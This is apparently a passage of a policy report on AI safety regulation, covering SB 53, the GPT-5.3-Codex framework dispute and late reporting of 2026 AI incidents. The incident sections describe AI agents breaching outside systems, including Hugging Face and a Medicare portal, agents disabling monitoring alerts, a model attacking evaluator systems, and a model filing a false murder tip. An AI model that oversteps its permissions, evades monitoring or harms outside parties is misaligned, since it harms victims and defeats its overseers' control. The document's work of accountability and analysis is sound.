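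McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop STREAM, a standard for what reports on chemical and biological tests should include. Developers following it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and how the results affected their decisions. Outsiders can use STREAM to check whether a report contains enough detail to judge the test. The standard doesn't establish how often developers' reports fall short, and a report could meet every requirement even if the test was too easy or too hard to be informative.

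Governments can reduce this dependence by having their own tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses.

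A regulator can at least compare these scores across companies, because all the models answered the same questions. But the scores don't measure how close any model comes to helping someone make a weapon. A model could answer two-thirds of the questions correctly and fail on the one step that a novice can't do without help, or it could answer few correctly and succeed on that step.

### Why developers limit access

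Security is the most serious reason to limit access. Each additional person or computer with access to a model creates another way to steal it, and some of these models would be dangerous if stolen. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. To address this risk, the unpublished US framework requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, according to Axios.

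Evaluators can also create risks. AISI accidentally gave one model a hacking exercise that had no solution, and the model then attacked AISI's test systems through an outside service. The attack set off a security alert but did no damage, and AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Before handing over a model with the filters off, a developer could reasonably ask how the evaluator protects its computers.

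Trade secrets are another reason to withhold a model's written reasoning, which can help a competitor train a similar model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw text from users. Government officials aren't competitors, though, and can sign confidentiality agreements. The White House order provides for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on disclosure. AISI doesn't explain why it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but it quoted the raw reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could evidently remove the obstacle.

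Speed is probably the hardest problem to resolve. A month's delay is expensive for a company whose rivals release new models every few months, and the most thorough checks are slow. AISI warns that pressure to keep up may make it difficult for outside evaluators to do the verification needed for a confident result. Developers have some interest in better testing. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators, some of whom would work inside the companies. But the developers can still restrict those evaluators' access or stop using them.

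An evaluator can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a secret or hiding a weakness, because the company will refuse the same requests in either case. But the evaluator can record what it asked for, what it received and when. AISI's note about the missing reasoning is a small example of such a record, which lets readers discount that part of the result. When CAISI or the NSA tests a model and publishes nothing, people outside the government can't learn whether the developer refused anything.

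## Safety plans and internal-model reports under California's SB 53

American developers can legally decline a government test, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest ones to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly report to the state on catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. The law also bans misleading statements about those risks.

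### What a developer must publish and send

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

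| Document | Contents | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use | Permanently on its website, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | The model's intended uses, plus summaries of the company's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model | The public |
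| Internal-use summary | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |

A system card can serve as the transparency report. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

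The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to help make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A developer that foresaw an internal model causing at most $200 million in damage would have nothing to report under this definition.

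The internal-use summary is also limited to assessments the developer has made. The developer can't avoid assessments altogether, because its framework must describe how it assesses internal risk and it must follow that framework. But it writes the framework itself, and Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for it.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Sincerity alone would not protect a developer whose claim had a weak basis. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, had a weak basis for expecting customers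 to keep their deposits for longer, even if they sincerely believed it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

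New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines.

| Law | Maximum fine for misleading information | Regular information about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Risk summaries, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Risk summaries, normally every three months |
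| European Union, AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | Mainly a general description of the company's safety processes |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the European fine for developers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently give the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the European maximum would be $600 million, while California's $1 million would equal about 26 minutes of revenue.

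SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a misleading statement stays on a company's website for 90 days, a court might treat it as one violation or as many. American banking law avoids this uncertainty by setting fines for false reports per day.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A safety framework describes how a developer plans to reduce risk, much like JPMorgan's statement that its credit portfolio would shrink. JPMorgan's supervisor had to find out for itself that the portfolio was growing. SB 53 makes the plan public and legally requires the developer to follow it, so outsiders can compare the plan with what the developer does. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, tried this within weeks of the law taking effect.

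On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had not applied to any earlier model. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds in all three of the company's hacking evaluations, so it chose the rating as a precaution.

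OpenAI's framework bars the company from releasing a model rated High without safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The company listed safety training, automated monitoring, a trusted-access programme for advanced capabilities, and enforcement against misuse. These measures mainly protect against people who want to use the model for an attack.

The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a model with a High cyber rating and that the company did not appear to have put them in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

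OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were needed only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this explanation in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal experts agreed with that result.

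Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. This seems fair, since OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it at any time. When a company first explains its wording alongside a product release, it is hard to tell whether the explanation is what the company always meant or an excuse.

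The evidence about autonomy is weaker than OpenAI's confident reply suggests. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks and make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". This doesn't refute the company, because a model that works for hours while a person steers it may still lack the autonomy that OpenAI had in mind.

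OpenAI also used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It assumed that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model was safe on autonomy because tests had not demonstrated the ability. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it might have had to add the extra safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

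Nothing reported about the dispute shows that OpenAI lied. It published the rating, the test results and its interpretation, and the critics built their case largely from OpenAI's own documents. But SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. If a court rejected OpenAI's interpretation, the company could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed that interpretation.

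The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to have followed. OpenAI maintains that it complied with SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He described its requirements as basically choosing a voluntary safety plan, communicating honestly about it, and changing it when necessary.

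In September the group made another allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than whether a model has long-range autonomy, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Judging autonomy requires a good test, which OpenAI says it doesn't yet have.

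California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack in July on the AI company Hugging Face. The case relies on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and that its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" conceal the extent of its violations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

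SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, considers that gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, had asked the state to strengthen it.

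### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

A company can weaken its safety plan without misreporting anything. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

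One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the pause may not make anyone safer. But the old pledge reassured people partly because it was unconditional. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies, called on Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments. It also recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Quantitative thresholds would also help with honest reporting, since a company can more easily dispute whether it has crossed a vague threshold.

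Anyone who relied on the old pledge could at least read the new policy and adjust, unlike JPMorgan's supervisor in 2012. A regulator is better off when a company openly weakens a promise than when it quietly abandons a strong one, even though the public may face the same risk either way.

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. For the three weeks after the release, people would be judging the model by an outdated framework. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would prevent this with little extra work.

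### Models the state has not heard of

The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because GPT-5.3-Codex was on sale and its system card was public. When only a company's staff use a model, there may be no published document on which to base a challenge. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders would have found it very hard to discover this themselves.

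Kwon and Casper identify several places where SB 53 lets the developer decide what to tell the state. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". A company could argue that its use was not extensive if a thousand employees used a model for a week, or if five used it for a year to run most of the company's experiments. The developer also decides which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new disclosure. A developer that retrains an internal model a little every day and connects it to another tool each week may never consider any single change substantial enough.

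New York's law will require large developers to register, which California's does not, but a register of companies doesn't list the models they are using. European regulators can demand documents from developers and fine them for false or incomplete answers, but officials have to know enough to ask. In Europe, detailed reports on a model are generally due when the company puts it on the market.

Kwon and Casper are right about these laws, but a regulator can sometimes ask about a model without knowing it exists. Bank supervisors don't know every trade in advance, but they can ask for the complete list. A legislature could let officials require every large developer to list the models above a certain size that its staff use, with the date each one came into use. Officials would then need to check that the list was complete, perhaps by comparing it with records of the company's computing, since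 a heavily used model requires a lot of it. SB 53 doesn't explicitly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand such a list.

The state has other ways to get information. In September 2026 the Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A subpoena can obtain internal records that a summary leaves out. But this one followed an attack that had become public, so it doesn't show that California could discover a dangerous internal model before anything went wrong.

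### How strong is the incentive to mislead?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the reports themselves in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They think developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in them, because published frameworks and reports create a written record. Regulators can use that record to hold a company accountable if a safety claim later turns out to be false or incomplete.

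A company has good reason not to invent a test result. Many employees may know the real figure, SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a danger or a violation, and a court case could expose the company's files. A company caught lying could also face more than SB 53's penalty. In its suit against OpenAI, California is asking a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender profits from those the state considers risky.

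However, the argument depends on somebody finding out. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models, and that a developer could then understate the models' risks. JPMorgan's emails and recordings were an excellent record, but the Senate obtained them only after the bank had lost billions of dollars.

The fine alone is also a weak deterrent, by the same arithmetic that applies to banks' false reports. Suppose an honest report would require a developer to spend $20 million on safeguards, and a false one has a 20% chance of being detected. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make lying unprofitable. A single $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $200,000. Cruise's fines were small too, but it also lost its permits to run driverless taxis in California. SB 53 doesn't require a permit to train or use a model, so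 the state can't revoke one.

Charnock and colleagues also describe several reasons a developer might want to withhold information. An accurate report might reveal weak safeguards, attract regulators' attention or help competitors. The prospect of disclosure might discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. If it must report every significant change, it might rush its reports or write them poorly. These pressures are more likely to produce omissions and softened wording than outright lies.

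The two papers are compatible on this point. A developer may gain little from making a false statement in a report that officials will read, but much from leaving out a model that officials don't know about. Charnock and colleagues have the better argument about specific, recorded claims. Kwon and Casper's argument matters more for California's current system, where the state receives only a summary and the law provides no independent check for omissions.

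### What an internal-use report would contain

SB 53 doesn't specify what an internal-use summary should include. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories. The last column of the table adds a way for a regulator with enough access to check each answer.

| Category | Example of a question for the developer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Run the same tests on both |
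| Usage | How long do the models work without a person steering them? | Sample the activity logs |
| Safeguards | Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitoring? | Repeat the attempt |
| Governance | Who can use the models, and for what are they forbidden to use them? | Compare the policy with access records |

They would prioritise four disclosures that they think carry little cost or risk for companies: how the abilities of internal and public models differ, which safeguards protect the internal models, which worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last could be especially informative, because a fall from 90% to 30% would suggest that models were making many more changes without human review, even if test scores had not changed.

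Their definition of an internal model includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because a company might sell a model with strict filters while letting its engineers use the same model without them to change its training code. If reporting ended when the model went on sale, the state would stop hearing about the more dangerous use.

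Delaney and colleagues propose that the developer answer questions and also explain in its report why using the model internally is acceptably safe. The explanation would cover both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it, with evidence about the means, motive and opportunity of each. Evidence about a model's motive might come from an experiment that appears to offer it an unmonitored chance to act against the company. For an employee, the developer might describe its security vetting.

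They would also require the report to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. Requiring that explanation would help when documents stop arriving without explanation, as JPMorgan's monthly reports did. A developer that omitted a test because the model was too weak for it to be useful would have to say so in the report, and an official could ask three months later whether that was still true.

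Models can move from internal use to release in less than a quarter, so the timing of reports matters. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a developer reports every 91 days and a model can enter internal use at any point in that cycle, a 42-day period has a 54% chance of passing without a report. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a report after any significant change in internal use, with no more than 90 days between reports. Delaney and colleagues propose a 14-day deadline once a new model invalidates the previous safety argument. For Mythos Preview, that deadline would have fallen on about 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

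No one outside government is publicly known to have seen an internal-use summary filed under SB 53. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and restricts access to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to include the summaries. The law explicitly requires the office to review developers' incident reports and has no such requirement for the summaries, though officials may well read them anyway.

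Some secrecy is justified because a description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a misbehaving model avoid detection. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether developers are filing forty pages of evidence or a single paragraph. Both research groups drew on documents that companies chose to publish, such as Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. As Charnock and colleagues suggest, a developer could publish a redacted version of its summary, because SB 53's confidentiality rules restrict only what officials can release.

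## Late and incomplete reports of AI incidents in 2026

California keeps developers' summaries of internal risk confidential, but some of those risks became public in 2026. During tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers or sent unwanted forms to government websites. The companies often reported these incidents late, and at least one disclosure was incomplete.

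A report can be late because the company didn't notice what its model had done, or because it noticed and waited to tell anyone. The table separates these two delays. Numbers in brackets are the days since the previous date in the row, and a dash means press accounts don't give the date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the affected body heard | When the public learned |
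|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal in Australia | 18 June | By 12 August (55 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September (14 days) |
| Anthropic: false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications to the US State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October, without the department's name |
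| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth breach | January | August (at least six months) | – | 9 September |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days) | Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

For the Medicare breach and the murder tip, most of the delay came before the company knew anything. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australians and did not know about the breach for the first 55. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police and did not know for the first 72. This is only a partial excuse, since the companies ran the tests, kept records of them and could have looked sooner. The discovery dates also come from the companies themselves. If someone at OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in early July, the 84-day delay would be much harder to excuse, and an outsider would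 need OpenAI's internal messages to find out.

### The attack that the victim announced

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July during a test of their hacking abilities, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

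Although the agents' activity was conspicuous, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own test. METR, which investigated the attack independently and published its findings in August, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI could no longer decide whether the public would hear about the attack. The public knew within three days of its end, compared with 98 days for the Medicare breach and 83 for the false murder tip. The affected bodies had not noticed either of those incidents themselves. A company attacked by someone else's AI has good reason to look for the cause and little reason to protect the developer. But it can disclose the attack before the developer does only if it notices it, and many public bodies are less watchful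 than a technology company.

The attack also prompted both developers to search their old records for other incidents of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer or user didn't intend. These searches uncovered most of the other incidents in the table.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In June, OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then hacked into Medicare's statistics portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The hack took place on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

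The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australian ministers called the impact minor, and Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't mentioned.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on such reviews and using about 7,000 dedicated chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The scale of this work helps explain the 55 days. It also means OpenAI had collected far more records of its agents' behaviour than it had been checking.

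The next 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

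Kwon was right about that lesson, because a company that needs a month to establish what its agent did can still send two sentences on the first day, saying that the agent seems to have entered the portal and that details will follow. Services Australia could then have taken the portal offline while OpenAI investigated. The agency confirmed the weakness in its portal about four days after reading OpenAI's email, including a weekend. Comparing OpenAI with the agency is a little unfair, because OpenAI was sorting through many incidents at once and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October.

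### An email to the public inbox

OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September to an email address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checks this inbox once a day and found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The email was fairly candid. It said that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. But it presented this as a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of mail to that inbox, although the most important fact was that an American company's AI had broken into a government system. In 2023 Cruise had also left officials to notice the most important fact themselves, but unlike OpenAI, it omitted that fact from its written report.

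Kwon said OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is plausible, since security researchers do report flaws to addresses like this one, and an engineer following that habit might never have thought of calling a minister.

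OpenAI had already had a much better opportunity to disclose the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, twenty days after the security team recorded it. The breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia story relayed by Antena 3's *OpenAI a folosit AI ca să scrie emailul*. Nobody has shown that Altman knew about it by then. If he did, his silence would be the strongest evidence of concealment in the case. Otherwise, important news had failed to reach the top of the company, the kind of problem JPMorgan's task force described in 2013.

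Antena 3 also relays a smaller dispute over whether staff had used AI to write the email. When a member of the inquiry asked Kwon, he said he didn't think so but offered to check. Within days, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the result. Kwon's answer was apparently wrong, but he had made clear that he wasn't certain.

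The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last 14 of the 98 days before the public learned of the breach, the period between OpenAI's email and the public announcement. Services Australia rated the incident as "low" impact and told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. Messages the government released in November show that the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent, and that a minister's staff worried that the company would announce the breach first.

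OpenAI can evidently report faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitored models in real time during training and had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That alert is only one case, and it came when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny.

In September OpenAI had also set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. It would report those that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in one of the released emails. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, about two weeks before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. But OpenAI decides when an incident is "ready", which gives it a lot of freedom over when the deadline starts. A stricter rule would count the days from when an employee first recorded the incident.

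### Anthropic's missing fourth breach

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

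If this is right, the models may have treated real companies' computers as part of the exercise. That would make their behaviour less alarming. It would also raise more concern about Anthropic's test procedures, because checking the internet connection before each test should have caught the error.

The July disclosure was incomplete. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to outside systems in January, three months before the earliest case disclosed in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity to find the four cases.

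There is no evidence that Anthropic knew about the January breach in July, and it was probably right to publish the first three cases before its search was finished. Had it waited until 9 September, when it published the fourth, the public would have heard about them 41 days later. OpenAI's mistake in Australia was to report nothing until its account was complete, and a regulator that punished every early report for being incomplete would encourage companies to repeat that mistake. It matters more that a company says its search is continuing and corrects the record when it finds something new.

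On 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of records and found nothing like OpenAI's breaches of Australian government sites. Nothing published since contradicts him. But Anthropic had already missed one breach for months, as the fourth case shows, so its search is only moderately good evidence that no such breaches occurred.

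### A false tip and twenty visa applications

Three days after the hearing, Anthropic published a report on another group of incidents. In one, it had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*.

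The false homicide tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted went to spam and never reached an investigator. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic said it had found the incident on 28 September, then stopped the automated test and added a further check for future tests, according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

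The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Their complaint is fair, but most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic told them nine days after it learned of the incident, which is still rather long for a false statement about a murder. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent those days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour to a gap in its instructions. They barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not expressly rule out submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The company acknowledged that similar behaviour could do much more damage as models improve, and said it would report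 new cases as it found them.

Anthropic's report also described a model that had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic didn't name the website, but it was apparently the State Department's. A department official said that an Anthropic test model had sent 19 visa applications in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

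If Anthropic found all the applications in late September, it had missed the May one for almost four months or longer. It withheld the department's name from the public but not from the government, since it had told the department and said it had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It may have done so at an agency's request or out of courtesy. But this left outsiders unable to ask the department whether Anthropic's description was accurate, whereas the Philadelphia police could confirm what had happened to the tip and publish their own dates.

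### The American demand for immediate reports

On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials meant to coordinate federal AI policy. After Anthropic's report, the Force announced that developers must report incidents at once and repair the harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, also the director of national intelligence, demanded that Anthropic be fully open with everyone affected (RMF24, *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

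This doesn't seem to be a new legal requirement, although some headlines treated it as one. The statement specified no penalties and no way to check compliance. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, and two days later Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something it was considering, according to MeriTalk (2026).

A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because the officials behind it run agencies with real powers and developers want the government's goodwill and contracts. The Force is also planning a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and hacks. Its recommendations are due 120 days after that first meeting, in mid-February 2027. Until then, a developer that reports late risks an angry statement from federal officials, and other laws determine whether it risks anything worse.

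The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can do more. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is also a vice chair of the Force, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. This evidence could show when employees first learned of an incident and why they waited, which no company's public statement has established.

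Baker Botts connects the FTC's tougher approach to the summer's breaches, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the FTC began investigating the two companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The investigation may therefore concern the companies' broader safety claims more than their delays in reporting. The FTC has not announced any findings.

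### Europe and Australia

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can also fine developers for giving misleading answers to its requests for information, a threat that the American Force's statement lacks.

The weakness is in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires an outcome such as a death, grave harm to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent reading file names on a statistics server, or sending a tip that ends up in spam, would probably not qualify. Yet such incidents could alert a regulator to a dangerous pattern of behavior before it hurts someone.

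Australia had no law requiring companies to report such incidents when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government, and both said they would welcome a law that required it. OpenAI's 29 days of silence therefore look more like poor judgement than a breach of a reporting rule.

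The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. On 10 November he accepted the review's 18 recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one of them asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, covering misaligned behaviour as well as hacking. Such a requirement would be much broader than the European duty, and would presumably cover an incident like the Philadelphia tip, in which the model behaved badly but did not hack anything.

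Albanese used firmer language than the recommendation, and promised mandatory reporting and a new AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not settled how quickly companies would have to report. A limit of three days from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost four weeks, but would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

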